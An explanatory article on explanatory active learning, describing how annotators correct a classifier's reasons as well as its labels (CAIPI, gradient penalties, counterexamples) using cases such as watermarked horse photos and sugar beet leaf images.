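# Active learning that asks annotators to correct a model's reasons as well as its labels

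## Correct answers reached for the wrong reasons

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "horse" to a photograph, after training on examples that people have labelled. Labelling takes time and often expertise, so in active learning the learner chooses which examples a person should label, to reduce the number of labels needed. In explanatory active learning, the learner also shows its predicted label and the parts of the input behind the prediction, and the person, known as the annotator, can correct both. Researchers developed the method because a classifier can predict the correct label from features unrelated to the task, and an annotator who can only supply labels cannot correct that reasoning.

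A classifier can correctly label a photograph of a horse almost entirely because of a watermark in the corner. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes this fault in a classifier that had excellent test accuracy. It was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images, in which about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a small tag naming their source. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained for the same benchmark also had excellent test accuracy, but it relied on the horse and its rider, and its output barely changed when the tag was removed.

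Later work found that watermarks affect the predictions of widely used image networks. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a publicly distributed network, VGG16, that uses Chinese-character watermarks to predict the class "carton". *Mark My Words* (2023) examined 20 networks trained on the ImageNet collection and found that 285 of the 1,000 output classes in one of them, GoogLeNet, were sensitive to such watermarks.

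The source tag is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Many papers call this a "confounder". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines shortcuts formally. In its definition, each task has a set of relevant features, a correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on the task. Water in the background is a shortcut if the task is to recognise waterbirds by their bodies, but legitimate evidence if the task is to recognise them by habitat. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, like the one between waterbirds and water, while others, like the one between horses and source tags, come from how the data was collected.

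A prediction is right for the wrong reasons when it is correct but relies on a shortcut. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) ask instead that a model's learned rules generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem.

Test accuracy cannot reveal the fault if the test data contain the same shortcut. They usually do, because developers tend to split one collection at random into training and test sets. A rule that labels any image with the tag as a horse then works equally well on both. Ross and colleagues deliberately created a shortcut that worked only in training. They added a small grey square to a randomly chosen corner of each image of a handwritten digit, and the square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but not in the test images. Their network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. On the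 digits without squares, the same network scored 98% and 96%.

The worse model can even have the higher accuracy. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, trained networks to tell healthy from diseased sugar beet leaves in hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light. One network relied on the gel under the leaves. It scored 99% on the ordinary test images, against 95% for a network whose reasons the researchers had corrected. When they replaced the background of the test images with average values from whole images, the uncorrected network fell to 50%, which is chance level, while the corrected one scored 82%. The gap was smaller, 81% against 87%, when the replacement values came from the background itself. Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural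 Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, point out that collecting more data of the same kind does not help, because the new examples contain the shortcut too.

### How the learner picks its queries

In pool-based active learning, the most common arrangement in applied work, the learner starts with a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled instances. It trains on the labelled set, scores every instance in the pool, and shows the annotator the highest-scoring one, called the query. The learner adds the annotator's answer to the labelled set and repeats the cycle until the budget (a number of queries or an amount of the annotator's time) runs out.

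The simplest way to score the pool is uncertainty sampling, which queries the instances whose label the model is least sure of. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, gave the method its name and tested it on the titles of news stories, where it cut the number of labels needed for a given quality by a factor of up to 500. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, states the usual form of the rule, which measures uncertainty by entropy:

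$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; -\sum_i P(y_i \mid x)\,\log P(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $x$ runs over the pool, $y_i$ over the possible labels, and $P(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to label $y_i$. With two classes, the rule selects the instance whose probability is closest to 0.5. In Settles's example of 400 points from two overlapping clusters, a simple classifier reached 90% accuracy with 30 labels chosen this way, compared with 70% with 30 labels chosen at random. The entropy rule remains a standard baseline in 2026.

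With "horse" and "not horse" as the two classes, the formula gives the watermarked horse an entropy of 0.14 bits at 98% confidence, out of a maximum of 1. A blurred picture that the model rates 60% horse has an entropy of 0.97 bits, so it goes to the annotator long before the watermarked one does. Uncertainty sampling works as intended here, because it is meant to select instances whose labels the model might get wrong, and the model has this label right. *Cost-Effective Active Learning for Deep Image Classification* (2017) criticizes such methods more generally for overlooking the large majority of instances, on which the model is confident. Lewis and Gale had already warned that a single classifier underestimates its uncertainty.

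If the watermarked picture did reach the annotator in ordinary active learning, the annotator would label it "horse", which agrees with the prediction and leaves the shortcut in place. Labels on horse pictures without a tag help more, because they push the model to learn what a horse looks like. But they don't discourage it from using the tag, which can remain as an extra cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues found this sort of mixture when they grouped their classifier's explanations for the horse pictures. The classifier relied on a horse and rider in some pictures, on hurdles and similar surroundings in others, and on the tag in still others.

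The harm appears on inputs like the tagged Ferrari, where the model is confident and wrong. A region of such inputs is called an unknown unknown. Uncertainty sampling avoids these regions, as it avoids the watermarked horse, because the model is confident about them. A model can therefore look better on its own queries than it is, and this gap is known as narrative bias.

### Explaining a single prediction

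An annotator needs a local explanation to see that a correct answer depends on a watermark. A local explanation accounts for a single prediction, usually by giving a weight to each part of the input. Two methods of producing these explanations recur throughout this literature.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and works with any classifier, because it needs only the classifier's outputs. For an image, it first divides the picture into patches. It then makes many perturbed copies, each with some patches blanked out, and runs the classifier on every copy. Finally it fits a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the list of patches present. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, describe the fit as a least-squares problem, which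 in slightly tidied notation is:

$$\min_{w,b} \sum_{x' \in S} k(x,x')\,\big(f(x') - \langle w, \psi(x')\rangle - b\big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|w\|_0 \le K$$

The sum runs over the set $S$ of perturbed copies $x'$. The classifier's output is $f(x')$, the vector $\psi(x')$ records which patches are present, and the factor $k(x,x')$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original $x$. The constraint allows at most $K$ non-zero weights, so that a person can read the result. A positive weight means that the patch raises the classifier's score for its prediction. With the watermarked horse, the score would drop sharply in copies without the tag and stay high in copies that keep the tag but not the horse. The fit would therefore put a large positive weight on the corner patch and very little on the animal.

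Input gradients require access to the model, which must be differentiable, as neural networks are. The explanation is the set of derivatives $\partial \hat{y} / \partial x_d$, which measure how much the predicted probability $\hat{y}$ would change with a tiny change in pixel $d$. Computing them requires no sampling, so it is much faster than LIME. On the digit images with grey squares, Ross and colleagues needed 1.54 seconds for one LIME explanation on a laptop and about 45 microseconds for one input gradient. This speed matters when explaining every instance in a large pool after each round of training.

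LIME and gradients often agree. In newsgroup posts they picked out the same words with similar weights. They disagreed on a table in which Ross and colleagues had joined flower measurements to tumour measurements. Removing the flower columns from the test data lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%, so the model was clearly using them, but LIME flagged only one feature, a tumour measurement. Gradients have a different weakness. They shrink where the model is confident. In a two-class logistic model the gradient equals the model's weights times $\hat{y}(1-\hat{y})$, which is 0.25 at the boundary between the classes and about 0.02 at 98% confidence. The relative sizes of the pixels' gradients stay the same, so a display can still highlight the watermark, but their absolute sizes are a poor guide to how much each pixel matters.

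Explanations are also estimates, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that fitting LIME adds several sources of uncertainty. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained models on data with a planted shortcut, pushing the models' explanations towards the evidence that people consider relevant. The objectives that acted directly on the explanations raised a measure of their plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average, while average accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. An explanation that looks right is therefore weak evidence that a model trained in this way no longer relies on the shortcut.

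A global explanation summarizes the whole model, for example as a short list of rules, so the annotator doesn't have to go through predictions one at a time. But Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, observe that such a summary can hardly convey the details of a complex model, and some faults stay hidden. Most of the systems they surveyed used local explanations, which each cover a single prediction, so someone still has to choose which instances to explain.

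### When no label can tell two rules apart

Ross and colleagues constructed a small example, often called the "colors" task, in which no set of labels, however large or well chosen, can expose a shortcut. Each image is a grid of 5 by 5 pixels in four possible colours. The corner rule holds if all four corner pixels have the same colour. The top-row rule holds if the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. Every image in class 1 satisfies both rules, and every image in class 2 satisfies neither.

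A model that has learned only the corner rule and a model that has learned only the top-row rule give identical, correct answers on every image in the data. Any training objective that compares predictions with labels scores them equally. Neither a larger sample nor a better way of choosing queries can distinguish them, because every image in the pool satisfies both rules or neither. Images that satisfy exactly one rule would distinguish the two models. They would make up about 38% of images coloured at random, but the dataset excludes them by design.

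Given this tie, the network learned the corner rule every time, whatever its random starting point. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule may be harder to learn, since three pixels can differ in 24 ways while four corners can match in only 4. If the user has the top-row rule in mind, the network is right for the wrong reasons on all its data.

Marking irrelevant pixels can decide between the two rules. When the researchers marked the corner pixels as irrelevant and penalised the network for large input gradients there, it switched to the top-row rule. They had to mark roughly 1,000 images, about 5% of the data, or only 50 when they included the marked images in every training batch. Marks can also reduce the number of labels needed. The network needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy without marks, but fewer than 100 when the researchers marked every pixel except the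 corners as irrelevant.

The perfect agreement between the two rules is artificial. Most horse pictures in PASCAL VOC have no tag, so labels do penalise a classifier that looks only for the tag. But if every tagged picture in the pool shows a horse, labels don't penalise a classifier for using the tag as an extra cue.

### Earlier ways of asking for reasons

Asking annotators for more than labels predates LIME. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had an annotator highlight the passages that made a film review positive or negative. They then trained a classifier to be less confident in its answer when one of those passages was missing. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, and for three of the four annotators they timed, highlighting and labelling together took roughly twice as long as labelling alone. Other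 researchers, including Raghavan and colleagues (2006) and Druck and colleagues (2009), let the learner query annotators about features directly, such as whether a particular word is a useful sign of a class. Teso and Kersting note that annotators sometimes find such questions easier than labelling. In 2015 Kulesza and colleagues presented EluciDebug, an email sorter based on an approach they called explanatory debugging. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) describes the system in detail. It showed users which words it relied on to separate work email from personal email and let them raise or lower each word's weight, but users had to find the emails worth correcting themselves. In 2018 Teso and Kersting combined such corrections with active learning in an algorithm called CAIPI, in which the learner chose the instance and the annotator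 could correct both the predicted label and the explanation.

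## The query loop, step by step

CAIPI joins an ordinary active learner to a local explainer. Teso and Kersting used LIME as the explainer and named the algorithm after the caipirinha, which contains limes, but the design allows for other classifiers and explainers. CAIPI needs only three procedures from them: one that trains the classifier, one that selects an instance and one that explains a prediction. It starts with a small labelled set $L$, a pool $U$ and a budget of $T$ rounds. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, list the steps in this order:

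1. Train the classifier $f$ on $L$.
2. Select an instance $x$ from $U$, using the current $f$.
3. Predict its label, $\hat{y} = f(x)$.
4. Compute an explanation $\hat{z}$ of that prediction.
5. Show $x$, $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{z}$ to the annotator.
6. Receive the correct label $y$ and, if the reasons need it, an explanation correction $C$.
7. Turn $C$ into counterexamples, which are copies of $x$ with the irrelevant part altered and the label kept.
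8. Add $x$ with its label, and the counterexamples, to $L$, and remove $x$ from $U$.
9. Retrain $f$ on the larger $L$, and go back to step 2 until the budget runs out or $f$ is good enough.

Ordinary active learning follows the same loop, but the annotator sees only the instance and returns only a label. The listing doesn't define "good enough", and accuracy isn't enough to judge this when the test data contain the same shortcut as the training data. But the annotator also sees how the explanations change from round to round, which Teso and Kersting compare to a teacher following a student's progress.

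### What the annotator does in each case

If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the annotator has nothing to correct, and the instance joins the labelled set with its predicted label.

If the prediction is wrong, the annotator corrects the label but not the explanation. Teso and Kersting assumed that the explanation of a wrong prediction must also be wrong, but a classifier could use the right part of a picture and still label a donkey as a horse. In a later paper, Schramowski and colleagues acknowledged that such an explanation may hold a clue to the error, but they also left it uncorrected.

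If the prediction is correct and the explanation is not, the model is right for the wrong reasons, and the annotator marks the parts that the explanation wrongly presents as relevant. Teso and Kersting write the correction as a set:

$$C = \{\, j : |w_j| > 0 \ \text{and the annotator believes component } j \text{ is irrelevant} \,\}$$

Here a component is a unit such as a word or image patch, and $w_j$ is the weight LIME gives component $j$. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) describes this third case as new to active learning.

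The set $C$ can hold only components that the explanation has already highlighted. An annotator can strike out the watermark in a horse picture but cannot point to the horse. Kiefer, Hoffmann and Schmid (2022), in *Semantic Interactive Learning for Text Classification*, call such feedback "destructive" and argue that people also want to show a learner what it should use. Someone also has to define the components in advance, which the 2021 survey lists as a disadvantage of CAIPI. Words are an obvious choice for text, but an image patch that covers both the watermark and a hoof would leave the annotator without a correct answer.

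### One document through a full round

This example of a round uses a short Reuters news item about new rates on the "short term discount notes" of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, a US banking authority. The item's correct topic is "interest", meaning interest rates. Kiefer and colleagues published a classifier's prediction for this item and the LIME explanation. The selection and the annotator's answer below are invented.

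The classifier, trained on a few labelled items, scores the pool. Suppose it spreads its probability for this item over several topics, so the item has the highest entropy in the pool and becomes the query. The classifier's best guess is "interest". LIME explains this guess and gives eight words positive weights. The largest are for "rate" (0.157), "rates" (0.113), "discount" (0.035) and "bank" (0.026), and the smallest is for "follows" (0.002).

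The annotator sees the text, the predicted topic and the weighted words. The topic is correct, and "rate" is a good reason for it. But "follows" comes from the phrase "as follows", which could introduce a list of figures in a report on any subject. The annotator confirms the label and marks "follows" as the only word in $C$. CAIPI makes a copy of the item without that word and labels the copy "interest". It then adds both documents to the labelled set, removes the original from the pool and retrains the classifier. The classifier now has the same text with and without "follows" under the same label, which should make it rely less on the word.

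The definition of $C$ does not depend on the size of a weight. The weight of "rate" is nearly 80 times that of "follows", so this correction takes the annotator's time and probably changes very little. LIME limits the number of non-zero weights, which at least keeps such corrections few.

"Short" and "term" also appear among the eight words, and they are harder to judge because together they describe a kind of loan, but separately they could mean many things. Kiefer and colleagues criticize single-word explanations for losing such links. Their explainer groups related words into topics and treats "short" and "term" as one unit.

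The explanations can be much worse in the first rounds, when the classifier has seen few labels. Teso and Kersting note that a bad explanation lets the annotator make an informative correction, but can also draw attention to irrelevant parts of the query. They suggest showing explanations only after a number of rounds.

### The explanation comes after the choice

The learner chose the news item before LIME had explained anything. CAIPI uses the same selection step as ordinary active learning. In their experiments, Teso and Kersting used uncertainty sampling for text and, for images, a closely related method that queries the instance nearest to the boundary between the classes. An explanation can influence later choices only indirectly, through the correction and the retrained model.

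This order keeps computation low because CAIPI has to explain only one instance per round. Ross and colleagues measured 1.54 seconds for a single LIME explanation. At that rate, explaining a pool of 10,000 instances would take more than four hours, and the learner would have to repeat the work after each round of training.

But the order also limits how many corrections the annotator can give. Teso and Kersting write that informative selection strategies pick instances on which the model is uncertain and likely wrong. When the prediction is wrong, CAIPI asks only for a label. In a two-class task, a model with accurate probabilities is wrong on half of its predictions at 50% confidence, so about half of those queries cannot produce an explanation correction. The other half can, but in those cases the model found little or conflicting evidence. The model is confident about the tagged horse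 pictures, so they are queried last.

Kiefer and colleagues raise the same objection, writing that active learning "might rarely contain correct predictions made for the wrong reasons". The alternative is to select queries by how informative their explanations are, which Teso and Kersting left to future work. They suggested one way to do this is SP-LIME, which picks a small and varied set of predictions to explain.

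### Steering a model between two rules

Teso and Kersting tested the full loop on two tasks, using a program in place of a human annotator. The program gave the correct label each time and marked every component that the explanation had wrongly presented as relevant. LIME relies on random samples and can give different explanations of the same prediction, so they ran it ten times per query and kept the components that came up most often.

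In the first task, the colors problem, every image satisfies both the corner rule and the top-row rule, or neither. The researchers chose one rule as the correct one, gave corrections according to it, and checked whether the classifier moved toward it, then repeated this with the other rule. The classifier received 300 features, one for each pair of the 25 pixels, recording whether the two had the same color. The corner rule depends on the six pairs among the four corners, and the top-row rule on the three pairs among the three middle pixels.

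The classifiers were linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin. This means finding the smallest weights that still separate the examples. The experiment used an L2 version, which measures the size of the weights by adding up their squares, and an L1 version, which adds up their absolute values.

The difference matters when two features carry the same information. Suppose a total weight of 1 on the pair is enough to separate the classes. Putting all of it on one feature gives a penalty of 1 under either measure. Splitting it evenly gives $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$ under L2, but $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ under L1. Spreading weight over all the features that help therefore lowers the L2 penalty but not the L1 penalty, and L1 solutions tend to leave most weights at zero.

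Corrections had little effect on the L2 model. It had trouble learning either rule cleanly, which Teso and Kersting attribute to the L2 measure because it let the model combine both rules even with the counterexamples in its training data. Corrections had a clear effect on the L1 model. Without them, it tended towards the top-row rule, which involves fewer pairs. Corrections favouring the corner rule shifted it towards the corners, and corrections favouring the top-row rule made it learn that rule faster.

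The researchers measured this in two ways. They split the learned weights into a part that matched the ideal corner rule, a part that matched the ideal top-row rule and a remainder, and tracked the first two over the rounds. They also compared the pixels LIME highlighted with the pixels the chosen rule uses, and scored the overlap by F1. This score combines the share of highlighted pixels that are relevant with the share of relevant pixels that are highlighted. If LIME highlights four pixels and they include three of the four corners, the F1 score for the corner rule is 0.75.

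The neural network that Ross and colleagues trained on this problem always learned the corner rule, whereas the L1 model favored the top-row rule. When two rules fit the labels equally well, which one a model learns depends on the type of model, so an annotator can't predict from the data alone which wrong reason will turn up.

The colors problem is an easy test for the selection step. A model that relies on the wrong rule does so on every image in the pool, so any query exposes the fault. The experiment shows that corrections can steer a suitable model once the annotator sees the wrong reason, but it does not test whether the learner can find the few instances in which a wrong reason is visible.

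### Better explanations of newsgroup posts

The second task was closer to ordinary use. A logistic regression classifier had to distinguish posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a Christianity newsgroup, and it chose its queries by uncertainty sampling. The researchers removed headers and footers, kept only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and reduced these to their stems. They also gave the simulated annotator a list of relevant words, about a fifth of the total, which they chose with a feature-selection method. To create counterexamples for words that the explanation had wrongly highlighted, they adapted the method that Zaidan and colleagues had used for film reviews.

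The explanations were consistently better with corrections than without them, both on the queried posts and on test posts that the annotator never saw. The improvement on test posts matters more because it means that correcting the model's reasons on some posts changed its reasons on others.

There is much less evidence on accuracy. The 2019 paper refers readers to the longer preprint for predictive performance. The preprint plots it in an appendix, but Teso and Kersting give no numbers for it in the text and claim no gain. Their clearest accuracy gain came from a separate experiment on clothing images, in which they added counterexamples for every training image and the learner chose no queries.

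Two features of the newsgroup experiment also make its result look better than an annotator could expect in practice. The researchers gave each post's explanation as many words as the post had truly relevant words, a number nobody would know beforehand. Also, an automatic method had decided which words counted as relevant. If it favoured words that predict the label well, as such methods usually do, it could have marked a shortcut as relevant, such as a name that happened to appear mostly in one newsgroup, though a person would probably strike it out.

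Teso and Kersting acknowledge that real corrections may be incomplete or mistaken, especially those from non-experts. They suggest giving the counterexamples less weight in training, but did not test this. The only people in their study were students who answered a questionnaire about a learning system and did not correct anything.

### The sugar beet leaves

Schramowski and colleagues applied explanation corrections to a real scientific problem, detecting Cercospora leaf spot in sugar beet, and a plant physiologist decided what counted as a wrong reason. Their paper describes this fungal disease as the most destructive leaf disease of sugar beet. The team sprayed plants with fungal spores, cut discs two centimetres wide from the leaves of these and untreated plants, and placed the discs on agar, a nutrient gel. A hyperspectral camera recorded each disc daily for five days at wavelengths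 from 380 to 1,010 nanometres, which extends beyond visible light.

The collection had 2,410 samples, 504 healthy and 1,906 infected. Only about half of the infected samples showed visible spots. The same disc appeared up to five times, so the researchers kept all its images together in either the training set or the test set, so that a network couldn't score well by recognising individual leaves. This didn't address the gel, which lay under the leaves in both sets.

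They trained one network on the full hyperspectral data and another on ordinary colour images, made from three of the wavelengths. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Since 79% of the samples were infected, a program that labelled every sample "diseased" would have an ordinary accuracy of 79% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. The hyperspectral network reached 99%. The researchers found this suspicious for such a difficult task and looked at the network's explanations.

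They used Grad-CAM for these, which produces a heat map from the last convolutional layer of an image network. That layer consists of many small maps, each showing where in the image a certain visual pattern appears. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the score for a class depends on each map, adds the maps together weighted by those strengths, and sets negative values to zero. The bright areas of the heat map are the ones that favoured the predicted class.

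The researchers grouped the heat maps by similarity and found that the hyperspectral network had just two strategies. It relied on large areas of leaf for healthy samples and on the gel for infected ones, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The gel worked as a shortcut because it reflected light differently under healthy and infected leaves. *Right for the Wrong Scientific Reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that the colour network used the spots where they were visible and often used the gel where they were not.

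The physiologist examined the predictions and heat maps and concluded that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers turned this single judgement into a mask for every sample, with zeros on the leaf and ones everywhere else. They then retrained the networks from the same starting values, with a penalty for relying on any area marked with a one. The paper calls this a simulated interaction because the physiologist did not correct explanations one at a time while the network was learning.

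| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, unaltered | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |
| Colour, unaltered | 89% | 87% |

The corrected hyperspectral network relied on the leaf for both classes, and for infected samples it often picked out the spots it had previously ignored. It could still classify samples without visible symptoms. The loss of four points on unaltered images is not surprising, since the network no longer relied on the gel, which was still a useful cue in those images.

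The rows with altered backgrounds give better evidence, but the researchers had to create these images artificially because they had no real test images free of the shortcut. The corrected network also lost 8 to 13 points of accuracy on them. Either it still partly used the background, or the unfamiliar images affected it in another way. The heat maps can't fully settle which, because training acted directly on the same kind of explanation and the researchers chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the results.

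Correction failed for the colour network. Schramowski and colleagues tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000 and found none that gave acceptable explanations in every training run. In some samples, the explanation moved from the leaf to the background after correction. They point out that the corrected hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths outside the visible range, which the colour images lack. Even if a penalty discourages the network from using the gel, it can't add the information needed to recognise an infected leaf without spots.

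In the same paper, the researchers returned to the horse pictures with source tags. They marked where the tags were in a training set of 1,470 images from five PASCAL VOC classes, then retrained a network with a similar penalty. Its explanations no longer highlighted the tag, but its accuracy on 782 test images fell from 78% to 73%.

Schramowski and colleagues give the full query loop, including the selection step, but do not describe how queries were selected for the leaf data, if they were. Every leaf sample had a mask, which was practical because one judgement about the background applied to all of them. If a shortcut appeared in only some images, and in varying places, someone would first have to find those images. The researchers leave open how many corrections a model needs and call for query strategies that keep the number low.

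## How a correction changes the model

An annotator's mark on a watermark changes the model only when a training procedure uses it. CAIPI turns the mark into counterexamples and retrains the classifier on them. Schramowski and colleagues instead retrained their sugar beet networks with a penalty for relying on the marked areas. Counterexamples work with any classifier, while the common penalties need a differentiable one. Both methods can fail if the explanation misled the annotator about what the model uses.

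### Counterexamples

Suppose the annotator confirms the label "horse" and marks the corner patch that contains the watermark. For each marked component, Teso and Kersting make a fixed number $c$ of copies of the picture, replacing that component in each copy and keeping the label and the rest of the picture. With two marked components and $c = 5$, one query adds ten counterexamples to the training data.

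The replacement can be random values, a chosen alternative, or the same component from another training example of the same class. The last option is risky when the component is a shortcut. If every horse picture had the tag, a corner copied from another horse picture would have it too, so the counterexample would not reduce the model's reliance on the tag.

Teso and Kersting use a linear max-margin classifier with two features, only the first of which is relevant, to explain why counterexamples should work. To put numbers on their argument, let $\phi_1$ be 1 if the animal is shaped like a horse and −1 if it isn't, and let $\phi_2$ be 1 if the picture has a tag and −1 if it doesn't. The training data are a tagged horse at $(1, 1)$ and an untagged dog at $(-1, -1)$. The classifier computes the score $w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + b$, and training finds the smallest weights that give the horse a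 score of at least 1 and the dog a score of at most −1. The solution is $w = (0.5, 0.5)$ with $b = 0$, so the classifier relies on the tag as much as on the animal's shape.

The annotator marks the tag. The counterexample is the same horse without it, at $(1, -1)$, still labelled "horse". The old classifier gives this picture a score of 0, exactly on the boundary between the classes. After retraining, the smallest weights that satisfy all three conditions are $w = (1, 0)$, again with $b = 0$. The original picture and the counterexample now both score exactly 1, which means that

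$$w_1 + w_2 + b = w_1 - w_2 + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_2 = 0.$$

The two pictures differ only in the irrelevant feature. Giving them the same score makes the weight vector orthogonal, or perpendicular, to that difference. Teso and Kersting derive the general form for any two counterexamples $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{x}'$ made from one query that lie on the margin, where the score only just meets its condition:

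$$\langle w, \; \phi(\bar{x}) - \phi(\bar{x}') \rangle = 0$$

The result depends on both pictures lying on the margin. If the counterexample only fades the tag, to $\phi_2 = 0$, the solution is $w = (0.8, 0.4)$ with $b = 0.2$. The tagged horse then scores 1.4, which puts it beyond the margin, and the tag keeps much of its weight. Teso and Kersting accordingly write that counterexamples approximate the orthogonality constraint. The approximation should improve with several copies of the picture, each with a different replacement for the tag. The derivation also assumes a linear classifier and classes that a straight line can separate. For neural networks, the evidence for counterexamples is experimental.

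### Penalties on explanations

Ross and colleagues leave the training data as they are and change the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises. Their "right for the right reasons" loss has three terms:

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\sum_{k}\frac{\partial \log \hat{y}_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the usual one for classification. For each example $n$ and class $k$, $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct label and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the model assigns to $k$. The term shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct labels.

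The second term contains the annotator's corrections. The entry $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the annotator has marked part $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how sensitive the model's output is to that part. Sensitivity to a marked part raises the loss, and examples without marks add nothing to this term. The third term penalizes large values of the model's parameters $\theta_i$, a common guard against overfitting. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the last two terms.

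Ross and colleagues differentiate the logarithms of the probabilities because this performed best in practice. In a two-class logistic model, this makes the derivative in the second term equal to the weight of the marked part times $1 - 2\hat{y}$. This factor has a size of 0.96 when the model is 98% confident, whereas the derivative of the probability itself would have a factor of only 0.02. The penalty is therefore strong for confident predictions, such as the one for the watermarked horse, and zero at 50% confidence. Uncertainty sampling selects pictures with confidence near 50%, so a mark on one of them has little effect until training has made the model more confident about that picture.

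Ross and colleagues decided against a loss that rewards large gradients on the relevant parts, because these gradients should often be small when an example is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They also chose a penalty over deleting the marked parts, since annotators can mark the wrong thing.

The strength $\lambda_1$ is hard to set. Developers usually choose such constants by accuracy on held-out validation data, but if those data contain the shortcut, a model that uses it may score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equally large, which required a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments. A value ten times too large or too small did little harm, but with a much larger value the network did no better than guessing. The uncorrected network had scored 55% on the digits with grey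 squares, and a penalty on the squares raised its test accuracy to the level it reached on digits without them.

They also propose a procedure for when nobody has marked anything. It trains a network, trains a second with a penalty on the inputs that had the largest gradients in the first, and repeats this until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert then chooses among several accurate networks that rely on different features. On the digits, the second network already matched the accuracy on clean data, but by the last round some of the explanations had returned to the squares, so the expert still has to check them.

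### The two methods on the same images

Teso and Kersting compared counterexamples with the gradient penalty on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They placed a small patch in a random corner of every picture, as Ross and colleagues had done with the digits. The patch's shade depended on the class only in the training images. For each training image, they added one, three or five counterexamples with random values in the patch.

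| Correction | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| One counterexample per image | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| Three counterexamples per image | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| Five counterexamples per image | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 89.8% | 85.3% |

One counterexample per image accounts for most of the gain. Only the version with five beat the gradient penalty, by half a percentage point, which is too little to rank the two methods. They differ more in how much training data they use. Five counterexamples for each of the 60,000 training images make a training set of 360,000, while the penalty needs no copies. Teso and colleagues give lower storage needs and shorter training as reasons the sugar beet study used penalties.

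Teso and Kersting call this a passive setting because the learner chose no queries. An annotator with a budget of 100 queries would correct at most 100 images, and the table doesn't show how much test accuracy would then rise.

Researchers have since replaced the input gradient in the penalty with other measures of what a model relies on. One version accounts for interactions between inputs, and another uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction. Teso and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison by Friedrich and others in which no method was best on every metric.

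### Marking what to ignore or what to use

An annotator can mark what the model should ignore, such as a watermark, or what it should use, such as the horse in the image. Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, compared these two kinds of feedback on Fashion-MNIST images with planted patches. In one version of the data the patch could be in any corner, and in the other it was in the same place for all images of a class. They added a term to the loss that compared the network's Grad-CAM heat maps with a mask of either the patch or the garment. They measured the overlap between heat map and garment with the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

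| Feedback | Accuracy, random corner | Overlap with garment | Accuracy, same place per class | Overlap with garment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 0.27 | 88.0% | 0.21 |
| Garment marked as relevant | 85.2% | 0.44 | 84.5% | 0.44 |
| Patch marked as irrelevant | 85.5% | 0.65 | 86.2% | 0.70 |

Hagos and colleagues conclude that annotators should mark what to ignore. Such feedback produced the heat maps that fitted the garments best, even though the masks did not show where the garments were. But both kinds of feedback lowered accuracy, and the study is a weak test of removing a shortcut because the network seems to have relied very little on the patches even without feedback. It scored 87.7% without feedback, compared with 48.2% for the uncorrected network of Teso and Kersting, and its heat maps hardly overlapped with the patches.

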